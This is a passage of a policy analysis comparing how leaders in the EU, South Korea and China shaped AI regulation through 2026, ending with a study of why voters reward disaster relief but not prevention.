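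The 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) explains that the proposal separated unacceptable risks from high and limited ones. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and to make developers of high-risk systems manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. A program that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, while a chatbot would only have to tell people that they were talking to a machine. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models because it was written 19 months before ChatGPT was released.

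An EU law normally needs the approval of both Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member countries vote. The Council settled its position in December 2022. Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28, and added duties for developers of foundation models. The two sides then had to agree on a single text in closed meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues.

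### The dispute over foundation models

By late October 2023 the negotiators were close to a compromise that put heavier duties on the most powerful models. On 10 November French and German officials asked for the rules on foundation models to be withdrawn, and Parliament's team ended a meeting early. Kai Zenner was an adviser to Axel Voss, a German conservative and one of Parliament's negotiators. Zenner told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room he would have given the Act a "maybe 0% or 10%" chance of passing.

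Macron made the argument in public a week later, warning against over-regulating AI (AFP, *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence*, 2023). Within days, a joint paper by the three largest EU countries was circulating in Brussels.

Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) held that the risks of AI lie in how people apply it, not in the technology itself. The three governments therefore accepted binding rules for applications but wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would have to publish a model card describing a model's purpose, its limits and the results of tests for bias and security. A public body might check the cards. Governments would consider penalties only if developers repeatedly broke the codes and failed to correct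 the problem. The three countries also opposed separate rules for the most powerful models.

France, Germany and Italy had enough votes between them to pose a serious threat to the law. A law of this kind needs the support of 15 countries with 65 per cent of the EU's population, and four countries with more than 35 per cent can block it. The three have about 47 per cent, so they needed only one more country.

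Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha had an obvious interest in the outcome. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, notes that Mistral co-founder Cédric O led the company's lobbying and had been Macron's digital minister until the year before. Germany's government supported Aleph Alpha, a developer with funding from SAP and Bosch. But these ties can't fully explain the three governments' positions, since Italy had no comparable company to protect. Macron was the only one of the three leaders who argued the case prominently in person. Ministers may have shaped the German and Italian positions more than Olaf Scholz, then the German chancellor, or Giorgia Meloni did.

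Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had a reasoned argument as well as a commercial interest. In a post quoted by Willison (2023), he compared a foundation model to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware, not the language. The comparison is weaker than it seems because a model, unlike C, might advise an amateur on making a weapon. A small business that builds a product on another company's model also can't inspect how the developer trained it or repair a fault inside it, so a law that covered only applications would put the duty on the company least able to carry it out.

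Voss rejected the three-country proposal. He argued that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, and that Parliament was asking for exactly that. European elections were due in June 2024, so failing to agree in December might have left the law to a new Parliament and Commission.

### What the three governments changed

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks, that included binding rules for models. *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act* (Meyer, 2023) describes the main ones. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it and summarise its training content. Developers of models that posed a "systemic risk" would also have to test them against deliberate attacks.

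| Question | Parliament's text, June 2023 | The three countries' paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on models | Yes, for all foundation models | Only a duty to publish model cards | Yes, for all general-purpose models |
| Heavier duties for the most powerful | No | No | Yes, normally above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Reducing risks | Every developer must do it | Left to codes of conduct | Only developers in the top tier must do it |
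| Outside checks | Independent experts take part in testing | A public body might check the cards | A new AI Office can demand information and examine models |
| Training data | Summary of copyrighted material | No specific duty | Summary of all training content, and a copyright policy |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

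The three governments lost on the main points. The final Act regulates models in two tiers and allows fines. It is stricter than the compromise text the Commission offered in late November, under which developers of powerful models would mainly have had to document them and accept monitoring.

They did get some concessions. Developers of smaller models escaped the duty to reduce risks that Parliament had proposed, and those that release a model openly, as Mistral often did, are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model is in the top tier. Codes also survived, but now a developer can follow a code of practice to show that it is meeting its legal duties, which apply whether or not it signs.

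It is unclear how many of these changes the paper caused. The October compromise had already moved the heaviest duties to the top tier, a structure the three countries opposed, so the paper was not responsible for that. It is more likely to have led to the exemption for open models, which suited Mistral and which several other governments had no strong reason to resist.

The top tier soon grew. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, and outside estimates put GPT-4 above it already. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, thought the threshold might eventually capture all new large models, according to its March 2024 analysis, *The European Union AI Act*.

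Macron kept criticising the rules after the deal, telling an audience in Toulouse on 11 December that they were "not a good idea" and that Europe risked regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", according to Brussels Signal (2023). Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, answered that the Act would strengthen innovation by giving companies legal certainty, as ANSA (2024) reports. France held out for several more weeks, but Germany and Italy had by then accepted the deal, and the 27 countries' ambassadors approved it unanimously on 2 February 2024.

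In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which irritated members of Parliament who had heard that the rules would harm an independent European champion. The final votes on the AI Act followed in March and May, and it came into force on 1 August. Later that year, Aleph Alpha gave up competing to build the largest models.

### The pressure for delay

The Act's duties were to start in stages until August 2027. Companies needed technical standards that specified, for instance, how accurate a high-risk system had to be and how to record its decisions. In May 2023 the Commission had asked two European standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament note. Many governments were also late in setting up the authorities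 to enforce the rules.

Political support was weakening too. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025, and in July a group of large European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission said there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and author of an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, urged the Commission to delay the high-risk rules. CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* reports that Sweden and Czechia had been pressing for months when Germany and France, the two largest countries, joined them.

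At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, France and Germany asked in a joint roadmap for a 12-month delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI, according to CADE's *European leaders advance coordinated push for digital sovereignty at Berlin summit*. Macron and Friedrich Merz, who had become German chancellor in May, both welcomed the delay, according to Heise's *Sovereignty Summit*. Macron's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said the Act had "too many uncertainties". Her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, preferred to build products first and then look closely at whether they were safe.

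Armangau and Genovese (2025), in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*, reported from Berlin that the Commission was due to publish its own plan the next day, and that a leaked draft already moved the main high-risk deadline from August 2026 to December 2027. Macron and Merz were therefore endorsing a plan that officials had already written. Earlier German pressure may have helped persuade the Commission, but the missing standards would have been a problem under any chancellor. Von der Leyen's position changed more, since the Commission she led had proposed the Act in 2021 and was now proposing to postpone much of it.

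The plan was called the Digital Omnibus on AI because an omnibus is one law that amends several others. Like the original Act, it needed the approval of both Parliament and the Council. Macron's position on the Act varied during these months. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he defended it against American criticism and stressed the protection of children, according to *Macron Defends EU AI Act in New Delhi* (2026). He could defend the law abroad and support its delay at home without contradiction, and companies complaining about the Act and voters worried about AI could each find something to like in his position.

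### Merz's campaign for industrial AI

Parliament and the Council soon agreed on new dates but disagreed about AI in products such as machines, toys and medical devices, which other EU safety laws already covered. Parliament voted for its amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It wanted to remove a list of these product laws from the Act's direct scope and deal with AI in each law separately.

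On 19 April, at the Hannover Messe, Germany's main industrial fair, Merz promised to exempt industrial AI "where possible" from what he called a regulatory straitjacket, according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*. Siemens, one of Germany's biggest manufacturers, wanted the same thing. Merz leads the EU's largest economy, but four days after his promise the member states rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI, as Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reports.

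Negotiators met on 28 April and gave up after 12 hours. Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* quotes Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and one of Parliament's leading negotiators on AI, who feared that Parliament's plan would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, blamed a "German EPP coup together with the far right". The EPP is Parliament's centre-right group, which includes Merz's party. She also said companies were being punished for preparing for August, because nobody now knew which rules would apply.

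The two sides settled on 7 May. They moved only one of the product laws on the list, the one on machinery. A news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre links this to calls from Siemens and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making equipment. Merz got part of what he wanted, but the credit is difficult to assign because Parliament had voted before his speech and the companies were lobbying everyone. His most likely contribution was to make it harder for the Council to concede nothing to Germany, and a larger role would be difficult to show.

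The change to machinery reduces protection for some workers, at least for now. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the legislators moved the machinery law from one section of an annex to another, which stops most of the Act from applying to machines directly. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the machinery law. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), who both work for Europe's trade union confederation, give the example of a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. If the AI fails to recognise a person, the driver may have no warning and no record showing why it failed.

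In 2023 Parliament defended strict rules against the largest governments. In 2026 the roles were roughly reversed. A majority in Parliament wanted looser rules, and the governments meeting in the Council held that majority back. A legislature will not always favor strict rules, because elections change it, and the June 2024 election had moved Parliament to the right.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

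The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is the final text of the omnibus. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to those rules to late standards and slow work by national authorities.

| Duty | Original start | Position in early December 2026 |
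|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | In force |
| Training staff to understand AI | February 2025 | In force, but employers now only have to support it, not ensure it |
| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | In force |
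| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | August 2026 | In force; systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Added in 2026 | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

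The rules on AI models that France, Germany and Italy had tried to remove in 2023 took effect on time, and the omnibus left them largely unchanged. It also gave the AI Office more responsibility for products that developers build on their own models. The postponed rules mostly cover applications, which the three governments had said in 2023 were the right thing to regulate. The application rules had more European opponents because a rule on hiring software, for example, affects employers and software firms across Europe, while the heaviest duties on models affect a small number of mostly American companies.

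The legislators also rejected some of the Commission's proposals. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that they kept a public register of systems that developers consider exempt from the high-risk rules, and cut the extra time for marking AI-made content from six months to three. The consumer group BEUC still thought the deal opened "dangerous loopholes", while the technology industry association CCIA called the postponement the "bare minimum". *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus was more cosmetic than real, because it delayed the Act's requirements without changing them.

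Her complaint is also the best evidence that the Act has lasted so far. Two years of pressure from large companies and the leaders of the biggest member countries produced later dates, one exempted sector and some lighter duties. By contrast, Parliament and the Council had not yet passed a companion proposal to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, and in February 2025 the Commission simply announced that it would withdraw it. But the Act's high-risk rules are untested because they have never applied, and governments that have postponed them once could do so again before December 2027.

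### A law passed without a president

South Korean lawmakers began introducing AI bills in 2020. An early version reached a committee in 2023 and stalled, partly because civil society groups objected to its principle of allowing new technology first and regulating it afterwards. It lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. In the next Assembly, members of both main parties produced 19 bills, which a committee merged into one and approved on 26 November.

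A week later Yoon declared martial law. The Assembly overturned the declaration within hours and impeached him on 14 December, which suspended his powers while the constitutional court considered the case. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December, while Yoon was suspended, with 260 of the 264 votes cast. The next day it also impeached the acting president.

Yoon played some part in the law. He had hosted the Seoul summit that May, he chaired a national committee on AI, and his government wanted a law by the end of the year. But the opposition controlled the Assembly and supported the bill too. Yoon had vetoed two dozen other bills and might have vetoed this one if he had disliked it, but there's no sign that he did. The law would probably have passed at about the same time with him in office, or under most other presidents.

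The Act is partly an industrial policy. It tells the government to support research, training data and data centres, and to write a national AI plan every three years. It also places four main duties on companies:

1. They must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, label what it produces, and make realistic fakes easy to recognise.
2. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, must manage risks, keep records, arrange human supervision and be able to explain results.
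3. Developers of the largest systems must assess and reduce safety risks throughout a system's life. The government's decree set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, and officials acknowledged in January 2026 that no model yet met the criteria.
4. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative.

South Korea's Act, unlike the EU's, bans no uses of AI, and it exempts systems built only for defence or national security. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. This would barely affect a company the size of Google, though bad publicity or an official order to correct a problem might matter more. These limits help to explain the 260 votes for the Act, since parties can agree much more easily on a law that offers an industry money and carries only light penalties.

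### Lee Jae-myung and enforcement

Lee Jae-myung won the presidential election of June 2025 after the court removed Yoon. He inherited an AI law that his party had helped to pass, which was due to take effect in January 2026. He had promised to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, with 100 trillion won of public and private investment. He appointed the head of AI research at LG as science minister and an AI executive from Naver, the country's largest internet company, as his AI adviser. People from the AI industry would therefore decide much of how the law applied to the industry.

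Start-ups wanted more time, and in a survey published in December 2025 by Startup Alliance, a Korean support organisation for young companies, 98 per cent of AI start-ups said they were not ready. A lawmaker in Lee's party had proposed suspending the duties on high-impact AI for three years. Lee's government did not suspend them, and the Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. The science ministry announced instead that it would impose no fines for at least a year, would open investigations only in exceptional cases such as serious harm to people, and would run a help desk for companies unsure of their duties.

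South Korea's rules have applied since January, but companies that break them have faced little immediate risk of penalties. The ministry announced the grace period, and it isn't clear how much Lee was personally involved. His appointments suggested that he favored leniency. But his main opponent in the election had promised a similar sum for AI, and Yoon's government had been just as keen on growth, so a different president might well have been as lenient.

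### Who decides how strict the rules are

The two laws support the view that legislatures and officials can produce lasting rules on AI without a leader's campaign. Who can introduce a bill and advance it seems to matter more. Britain's promised law could fail simply because Starmer did not pursue it, but members of the Korean Assembly could introduce and pass their own bills. Once the Commission had proposed the EU's Act, national leaders could stop it only by finding enough votes against it, which they did not do in 2023.

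Leaders had more influence after the laws passed, but how much depended on the discretion each law left to the executive. The Commission needed eight months and the consent of two other institutions to change the AI Act's dates, and it had to accept amendments it had not requested. Trump had ended Biden's reporting rule in a few hours. Lee's government was closer to Trump's situation on one point, because the ministry could suspend fines without the Assembly's approval.

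The EU's rules for AI models have been enforceable since August 2026, but the AI Office that enforces them is part of the European Commission, which chooses whom to investigate and how much to fine them. The Trump administration has repeatedly attacked European rules on American technology companies, so a large fine would be a political decision for Commission President von der Leyen as well as a legal one. South Korea's promised year without fines ends in January 2027, when President Lee's government can extend it or begin to enforce the law.

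## Xi Jinping and Chinese AI policy

Xi Jinping faces no legislature that could outvote him or act without him, as national leaders in Europe and South Korea did. He has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012 and has been president since 2013, and in 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. No opposition party or independent court can block his decisions. Even so, he has seldom intervened on AI in public, and Chinese regulators wrote most of the country's binding AI rules without any visible campaign by him. Jones and Olken found larger leader effects in autocracies, which might have led us to expect Xi to shape AI policy more than Sunak, Biden or Macron did.

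### Xi's speeches and initiatives

The Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior party leaders, holds a study session roughly every six weeks. An outside expert lectures on one subject, the members discuss it and Xi gives a speech, according to a translator's note in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Two of these sessions have been about AI.

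At the Politburo's first study session on AI, on 31 October 2018, Xi called for the "healthy development" of the technology. The government had published a national AI plan with targets up to 2030 the year before. According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), the session's lecturer, Gao Wen of Peking University, also sat on a committee formed to help carry out that plan. Xi was therefore taking advice from someone already working on the policy.

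The second session, on 25 April 2025, came a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that rivalled American ones. Most of Xi's speech was about chips, software, data, education and industrial uses. He also said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asked for faster work on laws and regulations, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

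On 18 October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing for countries in his Belt and Road investment programme. Under its short list of principles, governments should test AI according to its risk and keep it under human control, every country should have an equal right to develop it, and the United Nations should have a central role. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China the day before, and the Bletchley summit was two weeks away.

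The World AI Cooperation Organization is more substantial. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it publicly in July 2025, and Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its headquarters will be in Shanghai. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

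China had a signed agreement for a new international body two months before Støre, Stubb and their co-signatories asked the United Nations to explore creating one. The Shanghai organisation's stated aims, to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", are more modest than theirs. Xinhua, the state news agency, mentions no power to inspect models or penalise members.

The day after the signing, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines". He said AI must always remain under human control and urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Chinese officials often complain that American chip controls stretch the idea in this way.

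### The meetings with Trump

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the United States to coordinate with China on slowing AI development. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that on 14 September Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering". Ten days later Xi told Trump at the White House that their countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

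*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), by SCSP, an American think tank that studies technological competition, describes two modest agreements from the visit. The governments would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither government promised to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump warned during the visit that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports.

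The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that a human must always be involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. Both accounts may be accurate, and each government may have publicised the part it preferred.

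If Bessent is right, the agreement goes further than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, which said only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not say what counts as a major action or how either side would check compliance. Even an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds would count as "involved". The agreement would also not cover civilian frontier models. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

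### From a speech to a rule

Officials treat the authorised summaries of Xi's speeches in state media as a guide to what he wants, though the speeches have no legal force. The party's Central Committee sets broad priorities in its own decisions. In July 2024, for example, it called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The State Council (China's cabinet) and its ministries turn such priorities into work plans.

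Ministries can then issue regulations that bind companies, usually after publishing a draft for comment. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has been the main author of AI regulations. Technical committees write standards that give the details, such as which questions a developer should use to test a chatbot. Many standards are officially only recommendations, but a company that needs the regulator's approval has good reason to follow them. By August 2026 China had formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Statutes rank above regulations and standards, but they need a vote in the legislature and generally take longer.

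Xi's April 2025 request for emergency response systems shows how a leader's personal involvement can shape AI policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) traces many of the documents involved. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, appears several times.

| Date | Step | Force |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Chinese and foreign scientists ask governments to prepare for AI emergencies | None |
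| December 2024 | TC260 publishes a draft guide to emergencies in generative AI services | Draft |
| February 2025 | A new national emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases | Directs government bodies |
| 25 April 2025 | Xi calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Political instruction |
| September 2025 | TC260 issues the final guide | Recommendation |
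| October 2025 | The legislature adds a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law | Statute |
| 1 January 2026 | The amended law takes effect | Binding |

A binding law came eight months after Xi's speech on the same subject, which is quick. But the draft guide and the emergency plan were both older than the speech. TC260's final guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and sets out how companies should prepare for, detect, respond to and recover from an emergency. The committee had started this work at least four months before Xi asked for it.

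The new clause in the Cybersecurity Law is also weaker than it sounds, because it commits the state, not developers, to stronger monitoring, assessment and supervision of AI risks. The duty that regulators can enforce against companies dates from 2017, when the law began requiring network operators, including online AI services, to keep emergency plans for security incidents. The 2025 amendments raised the maximum fines for failing to do so, but the Cyberspace Administration first proposed heavier penalties in 2022.

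Xi's speech may still have helped get the AI clause into the bill, since the clause was added only in 2025 and officials had a strong incentive to show that they were acting on his instructions. The dates suggest that he gave existing work more priority rather than starting it.

### Rules that began lower down

China's most important AI regulations began at the Cyberspace Administration, not with a speech by Xi.

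| Subject | First draft | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | Register algorithms that can influence public opinion; let users switch off personal recommendations |
| Deepfakes and similar content | January 2022 | January 2023 | Label realistic fakes and check users' identities |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before launching public services that can influence opinion |
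| Labels on AI-made content | September 2024 | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden marks in the file |

China's AI rules often had specific origins. The algorithm rules followed years of official complaints about news apps that chose stories without an editor. They also require delivery platforms to protect their workers, a provision that came after a Chinese magazine showed in 2020 how the platforms' software pushed riders to break traffic laws. The deepfake rules came out five days before ChatGPT. China finalized the labelling rules in March 2025, a month before Xi's speech on AI risk.

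The generative AI rules provide the best evidence of influence from the top. The April 2023 draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. On 28 April, 17 days after the draft was published, the Politburo said that China should value the development of general-purpose AI and create a good environment for innovation, while also preventing risks. The final rules, published in July, only required developers to take effective measures to improve their data, and exempted systems not offered to the public. The Politburo's statement may have led regulators to soften the rules, but so may complaints from companies or the involvement of economic ministries, which cared more about growth and joined in issuing the final version.

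Even lower-level regulators in China can be close to Xi. The Cyberspace Administration is also the office of a party commission on internet policy that he chairs, so he could have instructed its officials privately at any stage. But they had their own reasons to regulate chatbots, because the party has long controlled what newspapers and websites publish. Developers must show that their models uphold "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules mainly target content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

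Scientists and companies have done much of the work on more extreme risks. Zhipu AI joined the Seoul safety commitments in May 2024, and seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set that December. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a voluntary framework for developers. It has "yellow lines", where developers should add safeguards, and "red lines", where they might have to stop developing or releasing a model.

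Xi's call for faster legislation has had less success. The State Council listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Its 2025 plan, published in May, a few weeks after Xi's speech, replaced that item with a vaguer reference to legislation on AI's healthy development. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research on AI legislation, and on 3 November an official at the state planning agency promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the next day that China still had no national AI statute.

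Some senior officials evidently think China needs more rules. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called in September 2026 for China to quickly create a comprehensive system to control AI risks. The delay in passing a general AI law may be deliberate, because ministries can revise their own regulations faster than the legislature can amend a statute, and the government does not want to hold companies back. Either way, Xi's control of the legislature has not produced such a law any faster than Starmer's large majority has in Britain.

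### How specialists interpret Xi's words

Soon after the April 2025 session, DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* collected the views of specialists on Chinese technology policy. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought Xi's comments on risk were his most direct yet and pointed to "imminent regulatory action". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society said such speeches matter because Xi uses study sessions to tell industry and the bureaucracy what he prefers. But he thought the main message in April was about chips and competition with the United States.

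Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI argued that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's safety policy. The word "unprecedented" was new and a whole paragraph on safety was unusual, but the leadership had called for safe and controllable AI in 2018. Wagner and Zhou doubted that the speech would speed up work on standards much, because standards bodies already had detailed plans. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed since 2018 despite large changes in the technology. The official summary did not mention large language models or AI that might surpass humans, and the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was known for older work on computer vision.

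The government's next steps fit Wagner and Zhou's view better than Singer's. It did act within months, but largely by finishing documents it had already begun, and the general law did not appear.

Singer also saw signs that Xi was following scientists. He traced Xi's description of AI as a global "public good" to a statement that Chinese and foreign experts signed in Venice in 2024. The same experts had asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies seven months before Xi did. The timing may reflect their influence, but China has had national emergency plans since the early 2000s, and officials could have extended them to AI without prompting from scientists.

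Others doubt that "human control" means the same thing in China as it does to Western safety researchers. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people in China trust the state to deal with a rogue AI by cutting the power, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible. Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese word for "safe" also means "secure". In April 2025, Xi used "controllable" both for AI that behaves reliably and for chips and software that do not depend on foreigners.

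There is good evidence for a diplomatic motive as well. Xi's foreign speeches combine human control with help for poorer countries and criticism of American restrictions, which appeals to governments that feel excluded from the AI race. He gives up little by saying this, because he has not offered to slow Chinese development. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. But diplomacy alone doesn't explain why Beijing updated its own AI risk framework that same month, or why it has an emergency plan and technical standards that are mainly for officials and companies at home.

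### The limits of the evidence

Outsiders have no evidence about Xi's decisions on AI comparable to the leaked draft and insiders' accounts of Trump's 2026 order. State media publish edited summaries of his speeches but no minutes of the discussions, and they do not report disagreements. Officials also have good reason to credit him with ideas that came from their own departments.

Published drafts and dates are more useful evidence. A guide that TC260 drafted in December 2024 cannot have resulted from a speech in April 2025, though an earlier private instruction might have prompted it. Changes between a draft and a final rule show that somebody objected, but not who. The largest gap in the evidence is what Xi prevented. If he rejected a strict AI law or a limit on training large models, nobody outside the leadership may ever know, because a policy he blocked would look the same as one nobody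 proposed.

China has also had no change of leader since 2012, so researchers cannot compare AI policy under Xi with policy under a successor.

### Did weaker constraints mean a larger effect?

Jones and Olken detected no leader effect among autocrats whose countries had political parties, so their results do not clearly predict a large effect in China. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members and controls every ministry. But Xi has concentrated power more than his recent predecessors, so findings about the average autocrat in a country with parties may not apply to him.

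Xi can act abruptly. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start, reportedly because Xi had personally decided to halt it. He could probably stop a Chinese company from training a dangerous model just as quickly and without a new law, though there is no public evidence that he has tried.

Xi seems to have had less effect on specific AI rules so far than his power would allow. Another party leader would very probably also have controlled what chatbots say about politics and supported the AI industry. American export controls would have pushed any Chinese government towards making its own chips. Xi's influence is easier to see in diplomacy, where his backing helped turn a proposal into an agreement with 29 signatories within a year, although the premier had announced the idea first.

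The lack of constraints on Xi may matter more for how long China's AI rules last. Merz and Macron needed months of negotiation to postpone parts of the EU's AI Act, but no institution could make Xi keep China's registration or labelling rules if he decided they were slowing Chinese companies down.

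## Why leaders take up AI risk and why they drop it

Unlike Xi, most of the leaders discussed so far have to win elections. Research on floods, hurricanes and droughts in the United States found that voters rewarded governments for helping them after a disaster but not for preventing one. If voters did reward prevention, these leaders would have a strong reason to compete over AI safety.

### Votes for relief but not for prevention

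*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares how American counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with the federal disaster money they had received. It distinguishes relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. Presidents don't cause natural disasters, so voters' reaction to the damage can be separated from their reaction to what the government did.

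They measured spending over the three years before each election as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person, because a few counties received far more than the rest. They then compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for nationwide effects in each year, disaster damage, and the governing party's previous vote.

The coefficient on relief was 0.454. The president's party therefore gained about 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or 0.77, percentage points of the vote in a county whose relief rose from $1 to $10 per person. At that rate, an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The coefficient on preparedness was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

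Yet preparedness worked. When the government spent 1 per cent more on it over two election cycles, damage in the next cycle fell by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million, while the extra spending cost about $6.7 million. Each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. Flood defences also keep working in later cycles, though they wear out. Healy and Malhotra assumed that they lose 6 per cent of their value a year and applied an interest rate of 4 per cent, which come to factors of 1.26 and 1.17 over four years. The total value of a dollar is then

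7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1),

or roughly $15. This is an average for past projects. If officials had already chosen the most urgent ones, the next dollar would achieve somewhat less, but it could achieve a good deal less and still be worth spending.

Governments spent money where it would win votes. From 1985 to 2004 the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief than others, but no more preparedness money. Emergency officials told the researchers that the focus had moved towards relief partly because critics had complained about failures to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew.

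The best-supported explanation for why voters ignored prevention is that the money did not go directly to individuals. Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals, while relief for whole communities, such as grants to clear debris, had no detectable effect on the vote. The benefits of prevention often arrive after a president has left office, but this delay does not seem to explain the result, because voters also gave no credit for projects that began and ended within one term. Large projects won no votes either, which suggests that the problem was not just voters overlooking small ones. The researchers had no data on media coverage, which may matter a great deal.

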